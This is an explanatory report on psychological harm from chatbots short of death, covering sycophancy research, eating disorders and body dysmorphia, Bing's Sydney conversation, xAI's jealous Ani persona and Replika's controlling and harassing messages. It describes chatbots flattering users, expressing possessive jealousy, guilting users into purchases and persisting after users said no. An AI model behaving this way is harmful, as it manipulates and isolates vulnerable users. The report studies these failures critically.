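# Psychological harm from chatbots short of death: possessive companions, eating disorders and body dysmorphia

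## What chatbots, eating disorders and body dysmorphia are, and what counts as harm

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. People use them to draft emails and fix code, but also to talk about their marriage, their diet or the shape of their nose, and these conversations can harm people without endangering their lives. One user of Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner, reported that the companion repeatedly said it wanted the user to date nobody else. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) takes this case from an online forum. A person with anorexia might ask for a week of meals and get a cheerfully worded plan that cuts her food even further. Judging such exchanges requires knowing how chatbots produce them, how the illnesses affect people, and what would have happened without them.

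### How a chatbot comes to speak as it does

Every modern chatbot runs on a language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it on a vast amount of human writing. The model predicts the next word of a passage, the training software adjusts the numbers to make the right word likelier, and the process repeats many times. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a physics lecture, a quarrel between jealous lovers or a thread in which strangers swap tips for eating less, because people have written plenty of each. In *What Are the Dangers Around AI and Body Image?* (Hastings, 2025), Emily Hemendinger, a therapist at the University of Colorado who treats obsessive-compulsive and eating disorders, says that existing Western material about appearance is full of weight stigma and a preoccupation with youth, and that chatbots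 perpetuate both.

A second stage of training turns this text-continuer into something that answers questions politely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Trainers first have the model imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people and existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

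In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that flattered users. By the company's own description, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI launched it despite some expert testers feeling that something was slightly off, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. Among other changes, the update had added a training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

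OpenAI's first fix, made late on a Sunday night, was to change the system prompt, which was quicker than retraining the model. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's messages. It can forbid a topic, set a tone or supply a whole personality, so the same model can serve as a tax helper in one app and a girlfriend in another.

The last influence is memory, the text about the user that the software stores and gives to the model along with the new message. This text can be earlier conversation or a short profile drawn from it. A user who has spent a month complaining about her husband may therefore get a different answer about him than a new user would.

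### Companions and assistants

An AI companion is a chatbot that people build or use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant, such as Replika or many of the invented characters on Character.AI. A general-purpose assistant is a chatbot that a company sells for any task, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The boundary depends on use as much as on design, so Knox and colleagues count any system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designers intended.

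Many people cross that boundary. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum about relationships with chatbots. Users named ChatGPT or another OpenAI system as the partner in 36.7 percent of cases, Character.AI in 2.6 percent and Replika in 1.6 percent. About 10 percent described a bond that grew unplanned out of practical work, while 6.5 percent had gone looking for one. These numbers call for some caution because Replika's users have their own forum, and because a language model sorted the posts and a second model agreed with its labels only moderately.

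Someone who already has ChatGPT open for a writing project can drift into a companionship with it without first deciding that he is lonely, finding a companion app and paying for it. Forum members also build companions themselves. They have the assistant describe its own manner of speaking, save the description, and paste it back into the settings whenever the voice changes. No company designed those particular partners, though a company did train the model to be warm and obliging.

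### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when the agreement or praise is untrue or against the user's interest. Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, so it does not count as sycophancy.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in real conversations. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. An automated grader checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged and kept praise proportionate. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12 percent of the guidance conversations, so they account for about a third of the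 sycophantic ones. The average across all other topics, including health, is near 7 percent.

In relationship conversations, Claude's typical failure was to agree that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only one side. It also helped people read romantic intent into ordinary friendliness when they asked it to. Users pushed back more often on this subject than on others, and the sycophancy rate was 18 percent in conversations with pushback, double the rate in those without. The 9 percent is a share of guidance conversations, not of all use, and Anthropic used its own model to grade its own product. Anthropic then trained on invented relationship scenarios. In a stress test on relationship guidance, its next model, Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's sycophancy rate, although the company could not isolate how much the new training had contributed.

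*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) checked three large collections of human ratings and found that raters had a surprisingly weak preference for agreement. That preference is the usual explanation for why models flatter users. In the collection with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5 percent of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9 percent of the time; the rest were ties. Much of the preference appeared where the user was right. An exception is relevant to this report. When users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points. Raters in another collection, which researchers had designed to capture diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

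Memory seems to be a more consistent cause of excessive agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of a fictional user directly before that user's question, and inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) used chat histories from 38 real students, who had each talked to a model for two weeks. They gave these histories to five models and asked for advice on personal disputes. With profiles distilled from the chats, over-agreeable advice increased by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4, but did not change significantly in GPT 5.1, so developers can apparently train most of the effect away.

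### Eating disorders and body dysmorphic disorder

An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness involving eating and body weight or shape. *Eating Disorders*, a reference page from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), describes the common ones. People with anorexia nervosa eat so little that their weight falls extremely low. They fear gaining weight, and many see themselves as overweight even while they starve. People with bulimia nervosa lose control of their eating and binge, then compensate by vomiting, fasting, taking laxatives or exercising heavily. Their weight may look normal. People with binge eating disorder also lose control and binge, but they don't compensate afterwards.

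In the American survey behind that page, conducted between 2001 and 2003, the median age of onset was 18 for anorexia and bulimia and 21 for binge eating disorder. It found that 0.6 percent of adults had had anorexia at some point in their lives, 1.0 percent bulimia and 2.8 percent binge eating disorder. A later review of 94 studies, which *The social media diet* cites, found rates of 8.4 percent for women and 2.2 percent for men for any eating disorder.

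Disordered eating is a wider category that includes harmful habits, such as restriction or purging, that may be too mild or infrequent for a diagnosis. *Global Proportion of Disordered Eating in Children and Adolescents* (2023) pooled 32 studies from 16 countries and found that 22 percent of young people screened positive for it on a short questionnaire. A positive screen is a reason for closer assessment, so this figure is not directly comparable to the diagnostic ones.

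Children may hide their symptoms or avoid help because of stigma (UCSF, 2023), and an ordinary weight can make bulimia easier to hide. *Remotely Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Adults With an Eating Disorder* reports that about 80 percent of people with an eating disorder never receive care, and that treatment begins on average five to seven years after the first symptoms.

Body dysmorphic disorder (BDD) is an obsessive preoccupation with a flaw in one's appearance that others see as slight or do not see at all. The worry is often about skin, hair, teeth or the nose. If it is about fat or weight and the person meets the criteria for an eating disorder, clinicians diagnose the eating disorder instead. The textbook chapter *Body Dysmorphic Disorder* gives a lifetime prevalence of about 2 percent. *Prevalence of Body Dysmorphic Disorder* reports that earlier reviews range from 0.5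 to 11 percent, partly because researchers use different screening tools. BDD usually begins before 18. A psychiatrist says in Mass General Brigham's *How Social Media Affects Body Dysmorphia* that some people with BDD spend three to eight hours a day at the mirror, picking at their skin or camouflaging the flaw.

Most people with BDD have little clinical insight, meaning they cannot see their belief about their appearance as a symptom. *A conceptual framework on body representations and their relevance for mental disorders* estimates that up to 53 percent hold the belief with delusional conviction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested models with fictional users who seemed more or less open to disagreement. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34 percent of the time with closed-minded users and 14 percent with open-minded ones. None of these users had BDD, but a woman who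 is certain that her nose is deformed will probably write like the closed-minded ones.

Reassurance seeking means repeatedly asking for a verdict to relieve anxiety. Each answer brings brief relief but keeps the worry going, because the person learns to need the next one. A clinical overview, also titled *Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, lists it among the compulsions of the illness. It reports that 54 percent of people with BDD seek reassurance or question others about their looks at some point, and 87 percent check mirrors. Other people naturally limit the habit. Hemendinger describes relatives who eventually snap that they have already answered, and patients who discount a mother's kind word because she is their mother. A chatbot has no such history with the patient and can answer the same question any number of times.

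Hemendinger thinks a chatbot can do harm with either reply when a patient uploads a photograph. Saying the face looks fine feeds the compulsion, while confirming that the teeth are yellow and crooked and listing remedies can deepen the depression and intrusive thoughts. She declines to comment on appearance and asks how the person is feeling. This is one clinician's judgement, and no trial of chatbots supports it, but it explains why making a chatbot kinder would not be enough, since any verdict on this patient's appearance is a problem.

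Privacy can also help. Someone too ashamed to tell a parent or a doctor may tell a chatbot, and if it steered her towards treatment, it could spare her some of those five to seven years. Anthropic found that some people said they had turned to Claude because they could not reach or afford a professional. Whether a poor answer harms such a person depends on whether it is compared with professional care or with no help at all.

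### What counts as harm

Most philosophers who write about harm start from the counterfactual comparative account, under which an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) calls this the most widely accepted definition, and suggests comparing the event with a chosen default action, since "nothing happens" is not always the natural alternative.

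Knox and colleagues apply the account to AI companions with two baselines, a world without the companion and a world in which the companion has a more responsible design. If a person is worse off overall than they would be in either world, the companion has harmed them.

Whether a chatbot has harmed someone can depend on the baseline. A lonely man's companion chatbot might comfort him every evening and reproach him whenever he mentions his friends, so that he sees them less. Suppose his wellbeing is 5 on a ten-point scale, and would have been 4 without any chatbot and 7 with a companion that comforted him and encouraged the friendships. He is then one point better off than with no chatbot, but two points worse off than with the better design. Knox and colleagues would call this harm, because they hold that being worse off than one viable baseline is enough.

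Knox and colleagues compare a product only with realistic alternatives, and they don't count a mere failure to benefit as harm. Without these limits, every mediocre product would be harmful, because anyone can imagine a better version of it. But harm can be hard to distinguish from a failure to benefit. It is unclear whether the companion left the lonely man two points worse off or merely failed to make him two points better off. His lost friendships suggest that it left him worse off in some way, even if the evening comfort outweighed that loss in the total.

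*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) handles the problem differently by adding a default level of wellbeing that depends on the context. To count as harmed, a person must end up below that default as well as below the alternative outcome. If the default for the lonely man is 4, his life without the app, nobody has harmed him. If it is 6, because a customer may fairly expect that much from a product sold as a friend, the company has harmed him. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so the disagreement is about what he was owed. For a commercial product, the better-design baseline seems fairer, at least where the company could have made a safer design, because the company chose the design rather than the user.

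A transcript alone cannot establish harm, because it does not show how the user would have fared otherwise. It can show a dangerous diet or possessive behaviour, meaning output that expresses jealousy or discourages other relationships. Anthropic acknowledges that its own conversation data do not show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. Knox and colleagues present most of their causal claims as hypotheses for the same reason, and propose testing them with methods that include randomised trials.

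## Bing Chat and Grok's Ani: jealousy without instructions and jealousy by design

A chatbot can act possessively without being told to, or because its developer wrote jealousy into the system prompt. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, with no instructions to be possessive, told a married reporter that he was unhappy because he was not with it. Ani, a companion that Elon Musk's company xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, had instructions to be jealous. The difference affects who is responsible and what would fix the problem.

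### Bing Chat, February 2023

On Valentine's Day 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, spent two hours chatting with the chatbot that Microsoft had just added to its search engine. Only a small group of testers had access. The chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft had code-named it Sydney. Roose's *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) came with the full transcript, so readers can check his account, which is rarely possible in cases of this kind.

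Roose started by asking the chatbot about its name and rules, and it politely declined to list the rules. In his fifteenth message, he introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people hide and repress. The chatbot first answered that it was just a chat mode and probably had nothing to repress. Roose asked it to try anyway and to be as unfiltered as possible, and it produced a long list of wishes, including to be free, powerful and alive. When it asked to change the subject, he pressed on, "as a friend". A safety filter deleted three of its answers. The two quarrelled, made up and agreed to be friends.

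Later in the conversation, Roose told the chatbot that he trusted and liked it. It offered to tell him a secret, and he asked for something it had never told anyone. In reply to his 44th message, it said that it was really Sydney and was in love with him. When he said he was married, it replied that he did not love his spouse. He objected that they had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner. It called the dinner boring and insisted that he was unhappy: "You're not in love, because you're not with me." Roose then tried five times to change the subject. When he asked about programming languages, it listed some, then lamented that it did not know the language of love. It gave an ordinary answer only when he asked for help buying a garden rake.

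The declaration was only partly unprompted, though Roose's column describes it as coming out of nowhere. He never asked for love, and he told the chatbot that it was making him uncomfortable, but he had spent an hour coaxing confessions out of it, and the declaration was another. Its last plea that evening came after he said he had the feeling it wanted to talk about something else. Roose concedes that he was pushing it on purpose and that most people would use Bing for homework and shopping.

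Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards, but it is hard to call him harmed on balance. He was testing a product and knew roughly how it worked, and a year later, in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife* (2024), he called the column probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. The transcript is more worrying as evidence of what the same model might have written to someone who came to it for company and whose marriage was already going badly.

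According to GeekWire, Microsoft had published an explanation, *The new Bing & Edge* (2023), the night before the column appeared. The company wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into answers outside its designed tone. It said the likely causes were that very long chats can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. Microsoft expected most users never to see this, because it took a lot of prompting. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love, but that the length and range of the chat might have contributed.

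Mirroring explains the first hour better than the second. Roose's confessional questions got confessional answers, but when he turned sceptical and then uneasy, the chatbot did not change its tone to match. A better explanation for the second hour is repetition. After declaring its love, the chatbot ended almost every reply by asking whether he believed it, trusted it and liked it, and by then much of the text the model was continuing was its own declarations of love. This is an inference from the transcript, and Microsoft published no experiment that would settle it.

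Within days Microsoft capped conversations at 50 turns per day and five per session, counting each user message and its reply as one turn. After the fifth turn, the software cleared the conversation and started a new one. Microsoft reported that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1 percent of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. It soon raised the session cap to six turns and let users choose between a precise and a creative tone.

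The cap was crude, but it would have ended Roose's session well before he brought up the shadow self. It would be a poor remedy for a companion app, whose customers come for long conversations. Microsoft also added guardrails, and by Roose's account other companies stripped their chatbots of anything like a strong personality. Roose thought Microsoft had done the right thing, but he found the new chatbots dull. In early 2024 he observed that no major AI company had been willing to replace Sydney with another eccentric chatbot.

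### Ani, July 2025

xAI was willing. Euronews (2025) described Ani as a blonde 22-year-old in the style of Japanese animation who could strip to her underwear on command. The company was also advertising for an engineer to work on "waifus", fictional characters whom fans take as romantic partners.

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing the system prompts for several characters, including Ani. A blog post, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, reproduces what appears to be the text of Ani's prompt. It instructs the model to play the user's "CRAZY IN LOVE girlfriend" in a committed, codependent relationship and to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION". Ani is "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, and is to shout expletives when she feels jealous. The model must not mention any of this unless the user asks. It is also to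 talk like a loving girlfriend and never like an assistant, initiate explicit talk most of the time, and avoid asking whether the user is comfortable with a topic.

The copy did not come from xAI, so it deserves some caution. But MediaPost's *xAI's Chatbot 'Companions' Raise Safety, Moderation Concerns* (2025) had quoted several of the same phrases in the week of the launch, including "codependent" and "always a little horny", and called Ani possessive, so the text is probably genuine as of summer 2025. The text may not describe Ani after that, because a developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

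xAI built a game around its companions as well. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026), an assessment by an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, describes how it works. Users raise their relationship level by spending time in conversation and by doing things the companion "likes". Keeping up a streak, an unbroken run of use, unlocks clothing for the character. The app also sends notifications that invite the user back into a conversation, including a sexual one. The game and the prompt push in the same direction, since someone who spends the weekend with friends both gives a jealous girlfriend something to complain about and may lose a streak.

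Reports disagree on whether users had to pay for Ani at launch. Euronews and MediaPost described the companions as a feature for subscribers, but Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok’s new companion feature* found them free in the iPhone app, and The Independent's *Musk’s AI launches two animated ‘companions’* reported that any user could switch them on in the settings. Age limits did little to restrict access. Apple's App Store offered Grok to users aged 12 and over at the time. By January 2026 the rating was 13 and over, and xAI's terms required a parent's permission for users under 18, but the app did not verify the date of birth users entered, and the website did not ask for one.

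### What Common Sense Media found with teenage accounts

Common Sense Media tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026, with testers posing as users aged 13 to 17. They used the iPhone app, the website and Grok's account on X, with free and paid subscriptions. In the app, they registered some accounts with the teenager's age and others with a false age. They tested text, voice, images, video and the companions, each with Kids Mode on and off.

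They found that the companions were possessive, spoke about the user's life with an authority they did not have, and presented themselves as more understanding, available and trustworthy than the user's real friends and other people the user knew. The companions also claimed to be real and to think about the user between conversations. When a tester proposed talking all night, the companion agreed at once. In its shorter review for parents, Common Sense Media warns that the companions may act jealous or try to influence decisions.

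The app offered users who gave an age under 18 only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. This should have protected teenagers who were honest about their age from most of this, but in long conversations Good Rudi began answering in the voices of the adult companions, with sexual content. Bing's chatbot had also behaved worse in longer conversations, and Microsoft had publicly described that kind of failure nearly three years earlier.

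Grok could also isolate people without Ani's jealous girlfriend persona. In one exchange about conspiracies, it endorsed the idea that friends are "just government plants to track your memes", and that real bonds exist only between "two awake minds like us". This looks more like sycophancy than jealousy, since Grok agreed with a suspicious user and presented itself as one of the few who could be trusted.

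The assessment is good evidence that these outputs occurred but weak evidence of how often. Common Sense Media warns that it may have missed some harmful outputs, and it used no sophisticated tricks to get past the safeguards. It doesn't report the number of conversations, the rate of possessive replies or which characters gave them, so readers can't tell how many came from Ani. It also doesn't make clear whether the testers did anything to invite jealousy. Because the test accounts only stood in for teenagers, the results can't show whether a real 14-year-old would see less of her friends. Common Sense Media also assessed much more than companions, and it criticises Grok's replies about eating disorders.

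Common Sense Media records no response from xAI about possessive companions. It does describe xAI's response to a different scandal in the same weeks, when people used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people and blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking".

It is unclear what has happened to Ani since then. By October 2026 Grok belonged to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which had released a model called Grok 4.7. *Grok Bot Is Now a Model Router as SpaceX Continues to Pivot* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that SpaceX's agent service had begun sending requests to whichever model seemed most likely to do them well, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models alone would not make Ani less jealous, because her jealousy was in the prompt, and a more capable model might play the part better.

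### Where the jealousy might come from

Knox and colleagues use the Bing transcript to illustrate a trait they call high attachment anxiety, a term from the psychology of close relationships. In a companion, it would mean excessive neediness, emotional manipulation when the user spends time with others, and hostility when the user seems unavailable. A user might then see fewer people to avoid these reactions, or become exhausted from reassuring the companion. Knox and colleagues propose several causes, all still hypotheses. Two cases cannot confirm or refute them, but some fit these cases much better than others.

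One proposed cause is the pursuit of engagement. If a company trains or designs a companion to maximise the time people spend with it, clinging may serve that goal by making it unpleasant to leave. This explains little about Bing. Microsoft was pleased that people were using the chat feature, but there is no sign that it trained the model to prolong conversations, and it limited them to five turns after problems arose. The explanation fits Ani far better, given the streaks, levels, notifications and paid tier. Even there, the link to jealousy is a guess. The prompt gives no reason for making her jealous, and whoever wrote it may have wanted a familiar type of character as much as longer sessions.

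Bing's jealousy most plausibly came from its training data. Knox and colleagues point to jealous forum posts and melodramatic fiction, and Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on novels in which an AI seduces a human. Training can explain why the model was able to write like a jealous lover, but the same training lay behind every other conversation with it, including those about lawn mowers. The reason it wrote that way that evening must therefore lie in the hour of confessions. With Ani, a few lines of prompt were enough to bring out the jealousy. One of them instructs her to "go full Literotica", after a website of erotic stories, which would have no effect on a model that had not already learned what such stories are like.

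Knox and colleagues also suspect that jealousy can come from designing companions to be believable, so that users suspend their disbelief about the companions' feelings and desires. xAI wrote Ani's prompt to make her believable. She grew up in a forgettable small town with a dog named Dominus, she can produce a heartbeat, and she is supposed to "feel real and three-dimensional". A girlfriend who never minded a rival might seem less real, so some jealousy could be a by-product of realism. Ani's prompt also requires jealousy explicitly, in capital letters. Bing's chatbot was chatty and overused emojis, but Microsoft treated replies like those Roose got as a departure from its design.

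Some users want possessive characters. Knox and colleagues note that Character.AI had one called "possessive boyfriend", and that people may model a companion on an insecure or controlling character they admire. Roose did not want this and asked Bing Chat to stop. Ani's users clearly chose a flirtatious girlfriend, but it is less clear whether they chose a jealous one, because xAI instructed the model not to mention her jealousy.

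Short product cycles that leave no time for testing, a less prominent item on their list, deserve more weight than they get. Scott told Roose that problems like his were impossible to discover in the lab. Yet Roose found his in one evening without technical skill, and a few employees told to chat for two hours about their feelings could probably have found it too. Good Rudi's lapses also appeared only in long conversations. But more testing would not have flagged Ani's jealousy as a fault, because it was part of the design.

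The list omits the case where a developer writes jealousy into the prompt. The motive may have been engagement or believability, but the instruction is the immediate cause, which makes the behaviour easy to fix. xAI could have deleted a few lines from Ani's prompt in an afternoon. Microsoft hadn't instructed Bing Chat to be jealous, so it had to shorten conversations and add guardrails around behaviour it could not fully explain.

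### Is a jealous companion just fiction?

A defender of Ani can argue that jealousy is ordinary entertainment, since opera and romance novels are full of possessive lovers and the adults who enjoy them come to no harm. Some users of Grok's companions describe benefits. In The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* (2025), a woman named Vivian says her relationship with Valentine, a male companion in the same app, got her to listen to more music, wear makeup again and return to writing poetry. Diego Garrido, who talks with Ani daily, wanted to help Musk improve the product.

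This defence succeeds for an adult who asks for a jealous character, knows that it is one and can switch it off. She has a good claim to be left alone with it, and she may be better off than she would be without it or with a tamer version that bored her. Knox and colleagues would add that people can want something now and also want not to want it, like a smoker who accepts a cigarette while trying to quit. That is a fair worry about a product with streaks, but a weaker one about a character somebody visits now and then for the drama.

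The defence that adults choose to use Ani does not cover minors, who could reach it easily. The website never asked for a birth year, and Good Rudi produced sexual content for accounts registered to teenagers, so xAI could not simply blame minors for giving false birth years. Nor can it rely on adult choice when it did so little to check who was an adult.

It also fails when the user didn't ask for jealousy. Roose was using a search engine. Someone who turns on Ani for light flirting and gets shouted at for mentioning another woman didn't choose that either, unless they had already read about the prompt in the press.

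The trouble I would put most weight on, were this a matter of taste, is different again: these characters talk about real people.

Bing's chatbot passed judgement on Roose's real spouse and a dinner the couple had shared, and Grok's companions compared themselves with the user's real friends. The companions' notifications can arrive while the user is sitting with those friends. These messages involve the user's own life, whereas jealous lovers in novels are jealous of other characters. Fiction is mostly harmless because it stays apart from the reader's life in this way.

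An adult can ignore them, as Roose did. It is unknown how many of Ani's users cannot, or how many see less of their friends because of her. Developers could remove most of the risk by keeping the jealousy inside the story. An adult could still ask for a furious scene about an invented rival, but a mention of dinner with a real friend would get a reply like "Enjoy your time with friends!", as Knox and colleagues suggest.

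## Replika: control and manipulation in users' own chat records

The evidence about Bing Chat and Ani comes mainly from one reporter, an exposed prompt and a team of testers. Replika's users, by contrast, have provided thousands of screenshots of their own conversations, which they posted online over several years.

Eugenia Kuyda launched Replika in 2017. Rödder's *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* traces the app to the death of Kuyda's best friend two years earlier, after which she began coding a chatbot to replace him. Users create a companion, choose how it looks and talk to it by text, voice or video. Kuyda describes it as a therapist, friend and partner in one, and says most users are over 30. Replika's maker, Luka, claims more than 30 million users.

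Replika is free to start. According to its help page, a Pro subscription lets the user set the relationship to "Romantic Partner", see unblurred messages and photos, including romantic selfies, and roleplay during voice calls. *Replika AI Companion*, a product listing from December 2026, lists the current plans at $79.99 and $89.99 a year and a limit of around 100 messages for free users. Romance is part of what Luka has sold, although Kuyda says only a small number of people use Replika for it.

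### What users posted

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) downloaded six years of posts, up to March 2023, from r/replika, the largest Reddit forum for the app's users. Software extracted the text from the chat screenshots in these posts and told the speakers apart by position, since Replika's messages appear on the left and the user's on the right. This produced 35,390 excerpts from 10,149 users, along with whatever the users had written about them. Most excerpts were a few exchanges long.

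Two researchers first tried to sort a sample using categories from earlier lists of AI harms, such as financial loss. Those categories didn't cover a chatbot manipulating its user or claiming to be unfaithful, so the researchers added behaviours from the study of human relationships. The final list had 13 behaviours in six groups. They coded 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts by hand and had GPT-4o code the rest. GPT-4o's agreement with the human coding on those 2,000 was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An excerpt counted as harmful if the user reported harm or distress, or if the chatbot's behaviour could lead to bad consequences.

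| Category | Harmful excerpts | Share | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 3,539 | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances, simulated violence, antisocial acts |
| Relational transgression | 2,676 | 25.9% | Disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity |
| Misinformation | 1,931 | 18.7% | False claims about the world or the chatbot itself |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 972 | 9.4% | Insults, prejudiced opinions |
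| Substance abuse and self-harm | 772 | 7.4% | Encouraging or making light of either |
| Privacy violations | 424 | 4.1% | Claims to watch or record the user |

The counts are probably somewhat high. The researchers found harm in 22.7 percent of their random sample, compared with 29.3 percent for the whole set, which suggests that GPT-4o flagged excerpts that the humans would not have flagged.

Relational transgression means breaking the stated or unstated rules of a relationship. Half of it, 1,358 excerpts, is disregard, which has little to do with possessiveness. In one excerpt, a user said that their daughter had been bullied, and Replika replied that it was Monday and time to get back to work. The reply was hurtful, but it looks like a weak model failing to follow the conversation. *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, 2025) includes a timeline showing that by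 August 2021 Replika was running on a customised GPT-2, a far more primitive model than the one behind Bing Chat.

Control, with 639 excerpts, is much closer to jealousy. When a user asked whether to leave work early, Replika said yes, "because you want to spend more time with me!!" Another message read, "I'll do anything to make you stay with me." (Zhang and colleagues altered the wording of some messages to protect users' privacy.) Manipulation, with 365 excerpts, is subtler. Replika made users feel guilty by expressing jealousy when they talked about people in their lives, and it coaxed users into purchases. One user apologized for not being able to afford a necklace for their companion. The companion asked for one anyway, and the user promised to try.

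In the remaining 314 excerpts, the companion made up an infidelity, either confessing to a crush or describing sex with someone else, and the user was the one left jealous. One user wrote, "My Replika cheated on me and she liked it."

Control and manipulation together account for 1,004 excerpts, less than 3 percent of the set, and some of those are about shopping. Zhang and colleagues don't count jealousy separately. These figures don't give a rate for ordinary use, because people post the conversations that moved, amused or alarmed them, and forum members may not resemble the millions who never post. Some users also provoke the chatbot for fun. In one popular challenge on the forum, users gave their companions virtual weapons to see what would happen, and a screenshot may leave out similar provocation that came before it.

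Still, hundreds of controlling messages across years of posts are much harder to dismiss than Roose's one strange evening. They show that a commercial companion sent its customers such messages, and what forms the messages took. Zhang and colleagues did not study how the customers fared, and a user might post a clingy message because they found it frightening or sweet.

### Who starts it and who carries it out

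Zhang and colleagues also classify harmful exchanges by who started the harmful behaviour and how directly the chatbot took part. The chatbot is a perpetrator if it starts the behaviour and carries it out, for instance by insulting the user, and an instigator if it proposes or normalises something harmful that the user would then do. When the user starts the behaviour, the chatbot is a facilitator if it helps or joins in, and an enabler if it only approves or fails to object.

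One Replika companion repeatedly said it wanted its user to date nobody else. If it raised the subject unasked, it was a perpetrator, because the demand was itself the possessive act. If it had urged the user to cancel a date, it would have been an instigator, because the user would have done the cancelling. The advice about leaving work is harder to classify. The user asked the question, but the chatbot encouraged leaving and gave a self-serving reason, so instigator seems the better label.

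In another exchange, Replika asked what the user could do tomorrow as a treat, and the user answered, "die". The chatbot recommended being mindful and enjoying the moment, then added that the user should just do their best. Replika was an enabler here because it encouraged the user when it should have intervened, though it had not raised the subject of suicide or offered practical help with it.

The two failures need different fixes. A developer could catch many possessive messages with a filter that checks only what the chatbot writes, since "I'll do anything to make you stay with me" is alarming by itself. That filter would allow "just do your best", which is good advice before a piano exam. To catch the phrase when it is harmful, the software would also have to interpret the user's message.

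The roles also require different tests. Testers can find a perpetrator by chatting normally for long enough and occasionally mentioning a friend, but to find an enabler they have to play users who hint at something dangerous. The same roles apply to conversations about food. A companion that writes a starvation diet on request is a facilitator, and one that congratulates a user on skipping dinner is an enabler. Preventing the companion from bringing up diets unprompted would not stop either behavior.

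The roles are less useful for assigning blame. Zhang and colleagues hold that responsibility is greatest when the AI is a perpetrator, and that in the other roles it may lie in design choices or missing safeguards. But Luka chose Replika's model, design and safeguards, so the company would be responsible whichever role the AI played.

### When users said stop

Roose told Bing's chatbot that it was making him uncomfortable, and it carried on. Many Replika users complained that the app did the same when they objected to its sexual harassment. Namvarpour and colleagues, at Drexel University in Philadelphia, studied these complaints. They did not study jealousy, but their findings matter here because users have the same few ways to make a possessive companion back off.

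The researchers collected 154,315 Google Play Store reviews written between 2017 and 2023. They removed very short and long reviews, then used software to identify 35,105 negative ones. An OpenAI model flagged 1,040 of these as complaints about harassment. The researchers read all 1,040 and excluded 240, leaving 800.

In 177 of the 800 reviews, or 22.1 percent, users complained that the chatbot persisted with its advances, including after they had said no several times. In 85, they described failed safety features. According to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, Replika says on its website that users can teach the companion to behave, and the app lets them vote down bad replies or choose a relationship such as friend or mentor. Reviewers reported repeatedly downvoting replies without effect. One had picked "brother" to prevent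 flirting, but the companion flirted anyway. Another told the companion about a real partner and got a sexual threat in reply.

In Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, 177 of 800 complaints (22 percent) described persistent disregard for users' boundaries. The paper misstates this main result as 22 percent of users. The 177 reviews are about 0.1 percent of all those collected, and harassment complaints never exceeded 2.97 percent of reviews in any month. These low shares don't show that harassment is rare, because most people who dislike an app delete it without leaving a review. Reviews also tend to be brief. Nearly 40 percent of the 800 were too vague to classify by context, and none included a transcript that researchers could check.

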